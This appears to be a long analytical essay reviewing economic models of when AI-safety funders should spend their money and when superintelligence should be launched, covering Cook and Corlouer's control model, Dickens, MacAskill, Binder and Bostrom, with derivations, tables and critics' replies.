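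Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers the same choice without a control model. It argues that longer timelines give planners time to build up resources and improve their strategy, in response to people who often favour preparing for short timelines because those worlds are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. Cook and Corlouer's model includes the growth of resources, but its funder never learns which research or policies work best, so it somewhat understates the value of waiting.

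### A single rate for uncertain inputs

The nine cases assume that the funder knows every input. In November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws nearly all the inputs at random many times to find a simple spending rule that does well on average. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6 percent of capital a year, divided equally between research and influence. If the rate could change once, the best rule was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. He warned that he had used few samples. The simulation also allows some spending after a warning that AGI is imminent, and he thought the rates would probably be higher if it did not.

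This supports change much less strongly than the nine cases do. They beat the 4 percent rule by up to 39 percent, but 4 percent is at the bottom of the best range for a fixed rate. Most of the advantage must therefore come from adjusting the schedule to a particular forecast and difficulty, which requires confidence in both. The result still favoured faster spending than in 2021, when Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, spent at most 2.6 percent of its AI risk money by Cook and Corlouer's estimate.

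### Objections and replies

The model assumes that all research comes from the funder's own spending, although universities and AI companies do a lot of it. Cook and Corlouer regard this as the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. They argue that the funder can ignore outside work if there is little of it, and that the funder's schedule hardly matters if there is a great deal. But this leaves out the case in between, where outside work brings preparedness close to Z₀. The funder is then on the steepest part of the curve, where its money does the most good.

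Cook and Corlouer describe the gains in their table as lower bounds because their solver can miss the best schedule. That is correct within the model, but the actual gains could fall below those bounds if the inputs are wrong.

Trammell, the economist who later wrote on parallelization constraints, thought the approach was largely on the right track but had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. His main example was that the results depend on the unit of money. Cook and Corlouer set η, the exponent on research spending, to 0.3 in normal times and 0.05 after a warning. With spending measured in millions of dollars, $100 million a year produces 4.0 units of research in normal times and 1.3 after a warning. With spending measured in billions, the same amount produces 0.5 and 0.9, so research appears more productive after a warning.

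Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning, and that the problem doesn't arise with a fund of billions of dollars. He planned to use one exponent with a multiplier in future. His reply answers the example, but the unit of money also affects the test in which higher values of η lead to faster spending. At $400 million a year, raising η_R from 0.3 to 0.45 makes the same money buy 2.5 times as much research. The faster spending may therefore result from cheaper research rather than a smaller penalty for spending quickly.

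Trammell also objected to treating all funders as one. Someone who controls only part of the money has to consider how other donors and AI developers will respond, which turns the problem into a game. Trammell had modelled it that way, and said this partly explained why his conclusions differed. Cook thought a single actor was a good enough approximation because safety funders share a goal and don't much affect how AI companies behave. He conceded that the approximation better suited his original subject, the risk of AI causing extreme suffering, which had roughly one large funder.

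Other readers doubted that there were enough good projects to fund. One suggested that much faster spending might harm the field by giving it a reputation for waste. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that funders lacked both people to assess grants and projects that could absorb a lot of money. They expect both problems to ease over time, but their model keeps η constant. The staff shortage has continued. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the funder Coefficient Giving, describes tens of billions of dollars waiting on very few advisers. A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage, but if it is real, funders have to hire grantmakers before they can spend at the high rates.

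### What has changed since 2022

The shortest of the three forecasts is now ordinary. It gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2030. Someone who held it in 2022 and has updated only on the fact that AGI hasn't arrived would now have a median of about 2032, the same as the Metaculus median in April 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecast from November puts AGI earlier than any forecast Cook and Corlouer tried.

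The fund has changed even more. The $4 billion was a share of $32.3 billion held by donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charity. More than half of that, $17 billion, was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the month after the report came out. In Cook and Corlouer's test, halving the fund lowers U from 0.32 to 0.22. The loss also weakens the case for their growth rate, because without his fortune the movement's money had grown by about 6 percent a year since 2015 instead of 20 percent.

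Spending has since risen quickly. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to AI safety, AI security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The expected 2026 commitment is a quarter of the fund in the 2022 model.

Far more money may follow. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the next wave of funding to the AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has now listed at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring, and nobody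 knows how much of the money will go to AI safety.

The 2022 model handles such windfalls badly, because money grows only in proportion to what the funder already has. A large enough inflow can change the model's advice, although Cook and Corlouer tried adding a flow of new donors and doubted that it would change much. Consider an original example based on the fixed-fund model, in which the median arrival is six years away under a constant hazard, interest is 8.5 percent and η is 0.3. A funder with $4 billion should then spend 13 percent a year. If the funder will receive another $40 billion for the same work in two years, and can't borrow against it, the best plan is to spend all $4 billion before then, starting at 57 percent a year.

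Whether donors should save is still in dispute. In the 2026 Forethought conversation *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors should hold most philanthropic money until AI is rapidly improving itself. By then investments might have grown 10- to 100-fold, and donors could hire AI systems instead of scarce people. Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor give away about 5 percent of its budget before the end of 2029. Carol N recommends 30 to 50 percent, or roughly 10 to 20 percent a year. One of her reasons is that future donors already hold AI shares. Their money will grow just as fast, so a donor who waits will have more dollars but a smaller share of the total.

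In Cook and Corlouer's model, money also has no value once transformative AI arrives, while MacAskill expects money to be most useful around that time. Cook has since said that capital most likely won't be useful after superintelligence, which would favour giving more aggressively.

Nobody seems to have rerun the full model with current inputs. Cook hoped to publish a corrected version, but the only direct extension is *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022), which estimates the value of better forecasts. The closest thing to a successor is a much simpler model in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens 2026). Dickens divides his own donations among the possible arrival dates in proportion to their probability and spends each portion evenly until its date. If AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or ten, he gives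 15 percent of his starting wealth a year for five years and 5 percent a year for the next five.

With a median of seven years until AGI, the rule sets spending at about 20 percent of the fund in the first year and less after that. Dickens's 2021 model gave only 5 percent for a median of ten years, but in that model leftover money still had value after AGI, whereas he now assumes it has none. The new rule also leaves out investment returns, which Dickens expects to be about 5 percent a year after inflation, too little to matter much over so short a period. One commenter argued that funds that bet on AI would return 50 to 100 percent a year, a rate at which waiting would always be better than spending in the fixed-fund model. Dickens answered that funds with exceptional records usually fall back to average returns.

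## A final period of intense work, and AI that speeds up research

MacAskill and Davidson's case for saving depends on money being unusually useful in the last years before transformative AI. Money could be that useful if funders get a warning that transformative AI is about to arrive, or if existing AI systems speed up research. Either might justify a crunch period, a late phase in which the planner spends the remaining resources quickly.

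### A fire alarm for AGI

Cook and Corlouer switched warnings off for their main results, but their full model allows for one, which they call a fire alarm. When it sounds, the funder learns that AGI is exactly T years away and can spend a fraction f of the remaining money. Spending is constant during the alarm, so if a share f_R goes to research, the research budget per year is

y = f·f_R·M / T

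and research grows according to

dR/dτ = y^(η_A)·R^(α_A), with τ running from 0 to T

where η_A and α_A replace the usual exponents. Nothing decays during the alarm, which gives the equation an exact solution:

R(T)^(1−α_A) = R(0)^(1−α_A) + (1 − α_A)·y^(η_A)·T

The equation for influence has the same form and includes the price of influence. The success function then uses the stocks at the end of the alarm period.

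To choose T, Cook and Corlouer imagined a leading company that has AGI but holds it back for safety reasons, much like the pause between capability and deployment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has analysed. They guessed that a less careful company would be half a year behind, with a 90 percent interval from one month to two years. They set f at 10 percent because funders might doubt the alarm or be unable to sell assets in time.

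They also assumed poor returns, setting the exponent η_A at 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 in normal times. They expected panic, secrecy that keeps outsiders from the most useful technical work, and developers who are wary of outside influence. Returns could also improve, since it would be clearer what AGI looks like and people might take the danger more seriously, but Cook and Corlouer gave these reasons less weight. They set α_A at 0.3 for both stocks, so earlier work makes alarm work more productive.

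A six-month alarm in which the funder spends 10 percent of the money raises U by 36 percent, and a one-year alarm in which the funder spends 20 percent raises it by 56 percent. If U starts at 0.32 in both cases, as in the other tests, it reaches about 0.43 and 0.49.

The spending rate is the same in both cases, 20 percent of the fund per year, so the longer alarm does better only because it lasts longer. With one-tenth as much to spend, research during the alarm would still go 89 percent as fast and influence would grow 79 percent as fast, so most of the gain comes from having a warning at all. A real warning may be hard to get. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme acceleration of AI progress may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

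### Why the alarm raises spending beforehand

Cook and Corlouer write that the alarm also increased spending before it sounded, "perhaps unexpectedly". They don't explain why. An alarm should be a reason to save, because it gives leftover money a use.

In the fixed-fund model, that is what happens. Suppose returns during the alarm are normal and the hazard is constant. Then the share of the fund to spend each year, k, satisfies

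(1 − η)·k + h·b·k^(1−η) = h − η·r, where b = T^(1−η)·f^η

This formula is an original extension of the earlier one, and reduces to it when there is no alarm and b is zero. An alarm adds a term on the left, so k has to be smaller. For a six-year median, 8.5 percent interest and η of 0.3, Cook and Corlouer's six-month alarm lowers the share from 12.9 to 11.7 percent. If the alarm released the whole fund, the share would be 10.7 percent.

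The most likely explanation for their result, inferred from their equations, is the combination of poor returns and the S-shaped success function. At exponents of 0.05 and 0.1, an extra dollar saved for the alarm buys very little, which removes most of the reason to save. The alarm also adds to preparedness whatever the funder does. A boost that raises the chance of success from 10 to 13.6 percent makes the curve 31 percent steeper at that point, but the same boost makes it 9 percent flatter where the chance is already 60 percent. Research done early, while the odds are still poor, therefore gains value relative to research done later. Richer funders spend faster in this model for the same reason.

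The exponent α_A also makes early work more valuable, but only slightly. With the 2022 research stock of 26 units and half the money spent during the alarm going to research, an extra unit of research before a six-month alarm becomes 1.02 units by the end of it.

Cook's later Monte Carlo simulation fits this explanation. In that simulation, which used normal returns during the alarm, he expected the alarm to reduce earlier spending.

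### Research that gets faster as AI improves

Cook and Corlouer suggest that users who expect powerful AI tools before AGI should set high returns for the alarm period. But AI has been improving research tools gradually, without anyone announcing a date. A simple way to represent this is to add research productivity, A(t), to the fixed-fund model:

dR/dt = A(t)·u^η

The rest of this derivation is also original. A dollar spent at date t now buys A(t) times as much research as it would have bought at the start, so the condition for the best schedule becomes

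S(t)·A(t)·η·u(t)^(η−1) = μ·e^(−rt)

If productivity grows at rate g, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

(1/u)·du/dt = (r + g − h) / (1 − η)

Spending should rise over time only while interest and productivity growth together outpace the hazard. (Gan's model of a laboratory's computing power has its own condition for delaying safety work.)

Suppose AI doubles research productivity every year for two years, and productivity then stays at four times its present level. During those two years, g is 0.69. With interest at 8.5 percent, r + g is 78 percent a year, which is within the hazard range implied by the AI Futures Project's November forecast. The table uses an η of 0.3.

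| | Hazard of 38% a year | Hazard of 92% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of spending during the first two years | +57% a year | −20% a year |
| Growth of spending afterwards | −42% a year | −119% a year |
| Spending at the start, as a yearly share of the fund | 12% | 51% |
| The same, without productivity growth | 51% | 128% |
| Chance that AI has not arrived after two years | 47% | 16% |

At the lower hazard, the best schedule increases spending for two years, until productivity stops rising, and then reduces it. At the higher hazard, the best schedule is front-loaded, because AI will probably arrive before the better tools do. Even then, faster research cuts initial spending by more than half.

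A funder who ignores the productivity growth and follows the old schedule loses only about 4 percent of the expected research in both cases. With η at 0.3, a large change in spending has a modest effect on the speed of research, so getting the peak wrong does little harm. The loss would be larger at higher values of η.

The formula also depends on what AI speeds up. If AI lets each dollar buy more research labour, the extra labour has the same diminishing returns as any other labour. Research then grows at the rate (A·u)^η, and η·g replaces g in the formula. A yearly doubling counts for 21 percentage points instead of 69, so spending should fall from the first day even at the 38 percent hazard.

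### Does AI add to human work or multiply it?

Productivity growth makes late work more valuable, but late work may still need earlier work to build on. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and humans and AI systems each do part of it. In the multiplicative model, humans direct and judge AI systems' research, so AI produces more when the humans understand more. The post suggests that under this model, a unit of human research experience gained today might be worth ten at crunch time.

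In a made-up example, the odds of success are even at 50 units of research, the steepness l is 0.1, and humans finish 10 units before the crunch period.

| Research by AI during the crunch period | Chance of success | Gain from an 11th unit of early human work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.2 points |
| 30 units | 26.9% | 2.0 points |
| 3 units for each human unit | 26.9% | 8.5 points |
| 100 units | 99.8% | 0.02 points |
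| 10 units for each human unit | 99.8% | 0.16 points |

If AI adds 100 units, early work matters little, as people who want to wait for the crunch period expect. But if AI adds only 30, early work becomes ten times as valuable as it would be without AI, because the total is close enough to 50 for each unit to matter. A funder can therefore dismiss early work only if it is confident that AI will do more than enough research, not just most of it.

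The two kinds of multiplication move spending in opposite directions. Suppose AI does all its research at once on a known date, producing three units for every unit that humans have finished, and the goal is to maximize expected research. A human unit finished just before that date adds four units to the total, because AI's three are counted with it, while one finished just after adds only itself. With η at 0.3, spending should drop by a factor of 7.2 when the date passes. If AI instead quadruples the productivity of new spending from that date, as A(t) does, spending should jump by a factor of 7.2.

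Both probably happen to some extent. One commenter reports that language models are useful only on questions the commenter could almost answer alone, since otherwise they can't recognise a wrong answer. This is only one person's experience, but it supports the multiplicative model for people who have to check AI's work. Another commenter doubts that human expertise in a problem will stay the bottleneck for long, and would rather work now on oversight methods that make it safe to use more powerful AI systems, which would help with every problem at once. The post's author objected that nobody can measure whether such methods keep the risk constant. They disagree about which early work AI will multiply, but both views favour doing some early work.

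### Leaving safety to the end

In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses “endgame safety” to mean work that people do at the last moment, when they are already building systems that could get out of control. He agrees that some of it is unavoidable, since nobody can check an AGI's source code before it exists, but he objects to moving resources to it from work that people could do now.

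His main reason is that researchers in the endgame will be short of time, because someone less careful will probably deploy AGI if they don't. Hiring ten times as many people won't make the work ten times as fast. New ideas can take years to develop and more years to win over sceptics, and complicated tools take time to build and test. Researchers may also discover too late to start again that the whole approach to AGI is wrong. In the control models, this supports a low η, and for some projects it implies a minimum duration that more money can't shorten.

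Byrnes also rejects the idea of hurrying towards the endgame so that the real work can begin. He compares it to having every safety researcher hibernate for some years, which is worse than having them work during those years.

Faster research doesn't weaken that comparison for work that has to happen in sequence. If a project needs two years at today's speed and AI triples that speed a year from now, a team that starts today finishes in 16 months, while a team that waits for the better tools finishes in 20. At a hazard rate of 38 percent a year, the first team has a 60 percent chance of finishing before the deadline, and the second has a 53 percent chance.

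The comparison works for people's time, which they can't store, but not for money, because a dollar spent today isn't available in the endgame. The best argument for concentrating effort late is therefore about saving money, and it depends on AI doing most of the research. One commenter on Byrnes's post imagines that the year before AGI could contain more scientific research than all of human history. Conceptual work that used to take years might take weeks if AI systems also do the thinking. Persuading governments and sceptical colleagues would probably still take years, so a funder who saves for the endgame should still spend money on persuasion early.

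This case assumes that people can trust the AI systems' research and that enough of those systems work on safety. The same commenter worried about the second assumption. If three companies have the best models and one of them focuses on safety, perhaps a third of automated research goes to safety. Two years later, with five more companies competing, that share might be an eighth. The commenter used this to argue for an earlier endgame, but it also shows that A(t) for the world's AI research can rise while safety research barely grows.

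### How much AI speeds up research in 2026

The strongest evidence of a large speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is progressing about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

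If the whole acceleration came from AI and built up over a year, a doubling implies a g of 0.69, and METR's range implies a g between 0.10 and 1.06. With 8.5 percent interest, waiting is worthwhile if g is above 0.30 at the 38 percent hazard, or above 0.84 at the 92 percent hazard. METR's range includes values above and below each threshold.

Those values describe last year's growth, but only future growth is a reason to wait. If research has doubled in speed and stays at that speed, A is higher but g is zero, and the funder should spend now. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This makes some growth likely but doesn't show how much.

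Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. If the work Claude led had taken no human time, each hour of human labour would have covered about 1.35 times as much work. That increase over six months is equivalent to a g of about 0.6 a year. Supervision does take time, so this figure is too high. It also measures a gain in labour, so in the model it should be multiplied by η. With η at 0.3, a g of 0.6 contributes 0.18 to spending growth.

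Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar distinction between faster labour and faster progress. Redwood guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.43. Anthropic thought that doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which Redwood considers far too pessimistic.

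Other internal measures are harder to interpret. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Staff surveys are also weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised the small sample and question framing of one that Anthropic used in its February risk report, and added that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

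In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark suggests that research productivity has been rising there too, but it is too general to use for calculating g.

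All these figures are about AI research in general, but the model's g is for safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. METR's estimate may be a fair guide for safety research that consists of well-defined experiments, but much safety research involves deciding what to study and whether a result means anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal Anthropic test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing the next step is closer to the skill that open-ended safety research needs, but a rate of agreement can't be converted into a speed.

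The hazard may rise with productivity, because AI that speeds up safety research also speeds up the arrival of transformative AI. If faster capabilities research doubled the hazard from 38 to 76 percent a year, the g needed to justify waiting would rise from 0.30 to 0.68. Safety research would then have to almost double in speed every year for the best spending rate to stay constant.

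## Choosing the launch date: Binder and Bostrom

In the models so far, the planner prepares for an arrival date it cannot control, but in another group of models the planner chooses the launch date. Safety improves during the wait, and the planner decides when the system is safe enough to launch.

Bostrom explained in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that waiting adds to state risk but not to transition risk, which he calls step risk. Asteroids are a state risk because taking twice as long to build a defence roughly doubles the chance of a strike before it is ready. A transition risk is more like crossing a minefield. Walking at half the speed doesn't double the danger, because the path has the same number of mines and a slower walker may have time to find some of them.

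Launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could go catastrophically wrong, which makes it a transition risk. Before the launch, the world faces state risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that a safe superintelligence might prevent. A delay adds to the state risk, but it reduces the transition risk if people use the time for safety research.

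### Binder's rule

In 2021 Binder published a model of this trade-off that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls "minimalist". Suppose that other threats could destroy humanity at a constant rate of δ a year, and that a successful launch would end those threats for good. The launch itself has a probability P(t) of ending in catastrophe, which starts at P₀ and falls at rate k a year, so P(t) = P₀·e^(−kt). Humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

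W(t) = e^(−δt)·(1 − P(t))

Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of k·P. It also costs δ·(1 − P), because a catastrophe during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. The best moment to launch is when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when the launch risk has fallen to

P* = δ / (k + δ)

With k at 10 percent and δ at 0.1 percent, the planner should launch when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, reaching that level takes ln(0.20/0.0099)/0.10, or about 30 years.

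| Launch after | Risk of the launch | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 80.0% |
| 10 years | 7.4% | 91.7% |
| 20 years | 2.7% | 95.4% |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 60 years | 0.05% | 94.1% |

On the best launch date, three of the four percentage points of remaining danger come from the wait and one from the launch. Launching 30 years after that date adds two percentage points of danger, while launching 30 years before it adds 16.

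The starting risk changes how long the planner waits but not the risk accepted at launch. A starting risk of 50 percent makes the wait nine years longer. If safety research makes no progress, the planner launches immediately under this rule at any risk below 100 percent, because a constant background risk eventually destroys a civilisation that never launches.

Not everyone would use the same δ. A government that fears for its own survival might put its background risk at 1 percent a year, which raises the threshold to 9 percent and shortens the wait to eight years. If that government then gets a technique that reduces launch risk from 15 to 10 percent, it still waits until the risk falls to 9 percent, so it launches sooner but no more safely.

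### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to a much narrower goal. He counts only the interests of people alive now (a person-affecting view) and leaves future generations for later work. The main state risk is then death from ordinary causes, which kill about 170,000 people a day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

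He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x)·1,400 > 40

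which is true for any x below 97 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit is 98.6 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't improve them, the limit is 33 percent.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 percent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. His later models add some of what this model leaves out, starting with the option to wait.

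### How long to wait

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 2.5 percent, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 0.07 percent. In Bostrom's appendix, the expected remaining life of someone alive today is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)·(1 − P(t))/m₁

The part before the plus sign counts the years before the launch. The rest counts the years after it, for people who live to see it succeed. Setting the derivative to zero gives the launch risk at which to stop waiting:

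P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

This is nearly Binder's rule, with personal mortality in place of extinction risk. Because m₀ is 25 times the background risk in the earlier example, the planner accepts a much higher launch risk. If launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the planner launches once it reaches 19 percent instead of 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, the wait is eight months instead of about 30 years.

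The table gives Bostrom's best delays, with one correction, along with thresholds calculated from his formula. For a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, Bostrom printed 14.3 years, but a commenter pointed out that the formula gives 31.4.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
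| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 0.1% | 93% | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. Each year of waiting leads to the deaths of 2.5 percent of the people alive today. If safety improves very slowly, a year's wait reduces the risk too little to justify those deaths. If it improves very fast, a short wait removes most of the risk, and waiting longer adds little. The optimal delay is longest at rates in between. For a starting risk of 50 percent, it peaks at 9.6 years, when risk falls by about 8 percent a year.

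Another commenter worried that a planner who repeated the calculation every year would keep postponing the launch. That doesn't happen here, because the threshold is a fixed level of risk. As long as safety research continues, next year's calculation gives the same launch date as this year's.

### Discounting and the quality of life

Bostrom then adds a discount rate, ρ, for people who care less about the distant future. Discounting removes most of the value of centuries of extra life but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. The threshold becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k), which is always lower than without discounting. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a planner who starts at 20 percent risk and makes 10 percent progress a year waits 2.6 years instead of eight months. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the best delay rises from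 zero to 29 years.

A better life after the launch makes the planner launch sooner. If life becomes twice as good, the planner who was going to wait 2.6 years launches immediately. But at 10 percent progress and a 3 percent discount rate, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching at a risk above 34 percent. This limit is (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + k), which is Binder's rule with m₀ + ρ as the background risk. When the years before the launch are worth almost nothing compared with those after it, the planner cares only about reaching the period after the launch, as in Binder's model.

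Discounting can also bring the launch forward if the future is much better than the present, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for it. At 10 percent progress, a 3 percent discount rate lowers the threshold from 19 to 15 percent if life stays equally good, but raises it to 32 percent if life becomes ten times as good.

People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Bostrom models this with a level of risk aversion taken from health economics. In the version with discounting and a doubled quality of life, adding this risk aversion lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the starting risk is 50 percent. The planner still launches when the risk is 21 percent.

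### Getting there fast, then pausing

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He divides the time into the years before AGI is available and a possible pause between that point and the launch. In his scenarios, launch risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year before AGI, and then at changing rates during the pause:

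| Part of the pause | Yearly fall in launch risk |
|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next year | 25% |
| Next five years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | 2% |

The first 1.3 years of the pause nearly halve the risk, a reduction that would take almost 13 years if risk fell by 5 percent a year. If AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, the best pause lasts nine months for a starting risk of 20 percent, 1.3 years for 50 percent and five years for 95 percent.

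Bostrom also lets the planner bring AGI forward. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would have arrived by default.

The advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress. Bostrom's main table of pauses combines eight scenarios with seven starting risks. A pause is recommended in 44 of the combinations, and in 32 of those it ends exactly where he assumed that progress would slow down. The burst is plausible, but he has no measurements to support it. If the necessary safety research takes years to do in sequence, as Byrnes argues about endgame work, a planner who hurries to AGI gives up time that the pause can't replace.

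The best pause also depends on changes in ordinary mortality. If medicine cut the annual death rate to 0.07 percent before the launch, the best pause for a planner who already has AGI and faces a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous, the pause should be shorter.

In Bostrom's last model, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is, but can test it. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Each time research cuts the risk by another 20 percent, the planner runs a test, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. The best plan therefore depends on the test results. When AGI is five years off and progress is 5 percent a year, testing delays the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after AGI and reduces the average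 risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, good results allow the planner to launch two years sooner on average, at slightly higher risk. Testing raises expected utility in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4 percent, partly because Bostrom assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

### Future generations and other people's wishes

Most published replies object to the goal. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch, calculated from the model's formula, fell from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

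Such a small concession has a large effect because life expectancy changes little with the launch date near the optimum. In this case, waiting eight months adds less than one year to expected life compared with launching today, and waiting five years lowers it by only about 2 percent. A planner with even modest concern for anyone the calculation leaves out therefore has a strong reason to wait longer.

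Jan Kulveit objected that the model misrepresents the preferences of even the people it counts, who want their children to live happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom's paper argues that concern for younger relatives is roughly balanced by young people's concern for older ones. That may be true of relatives who are alive today, but it doesn't cover a wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics and was studying one part of a more complicated position. One commenter defended the use of that view, arguing that people's spending and falling birth rates show little concern for distant generations. Others replied that caring less about the future is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

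Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom distance himself from conclusions that policymakers may take literally. He also objects that the paper never discusses consent, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. The model's use of average life expectancy obscures who bears the risk and who benefits. Bostrom does note that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose or less time to wait. But another commenter asked whether everyone would receive the extra centuries, or only those who could pay.

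Other commenters proposed extending life without superintelligence, through better medicine or by preserving bodies or brains until doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait. He calculated what happens if medicine succeeds, but didn't include a probability that it will.

### Would anyone use a pause well?

Bostrom warns that his models treat the launch date as if someone could set it directly. In practice, a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or produce rules that add paperwork without reducing risk. It could push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries. Computing power and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

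One commenter replied that most of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in computing and algorithms and would end only when there was agreement on safety. This addresses the worry about a sudden jump afterwards, but not the worry that an attempt at a good pause could produce a bad one.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to work on safety. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He says any such lead is only "a small number of months", which is long enough for the first burst of safety progress but too short for the 1.3-year pause that his model often favours. A longer pause would require competitors or governments to cooperate.

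Some people who support a pause want it to come late. Davidson tentatively prefers an international pause in two years to one now. He still supports efforts to bring a pause closer, because the world is far from ready for one. Bostrom's model gives a reason to prefer the later pause, provided the world can still arrange one then.

### When standing still is dangerous

Binder's δ stays constant until the launch, but technology can also change the background risk. Economists had earlier used models to weigh the benefits of growth against its dangers, as in Jones's work on consumption and survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to the assumption in much of this literature that a world without growth is perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, faster development can reduce total risk by bringing forward technical solutions. It also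 makes societies richer and so willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may easily be high.

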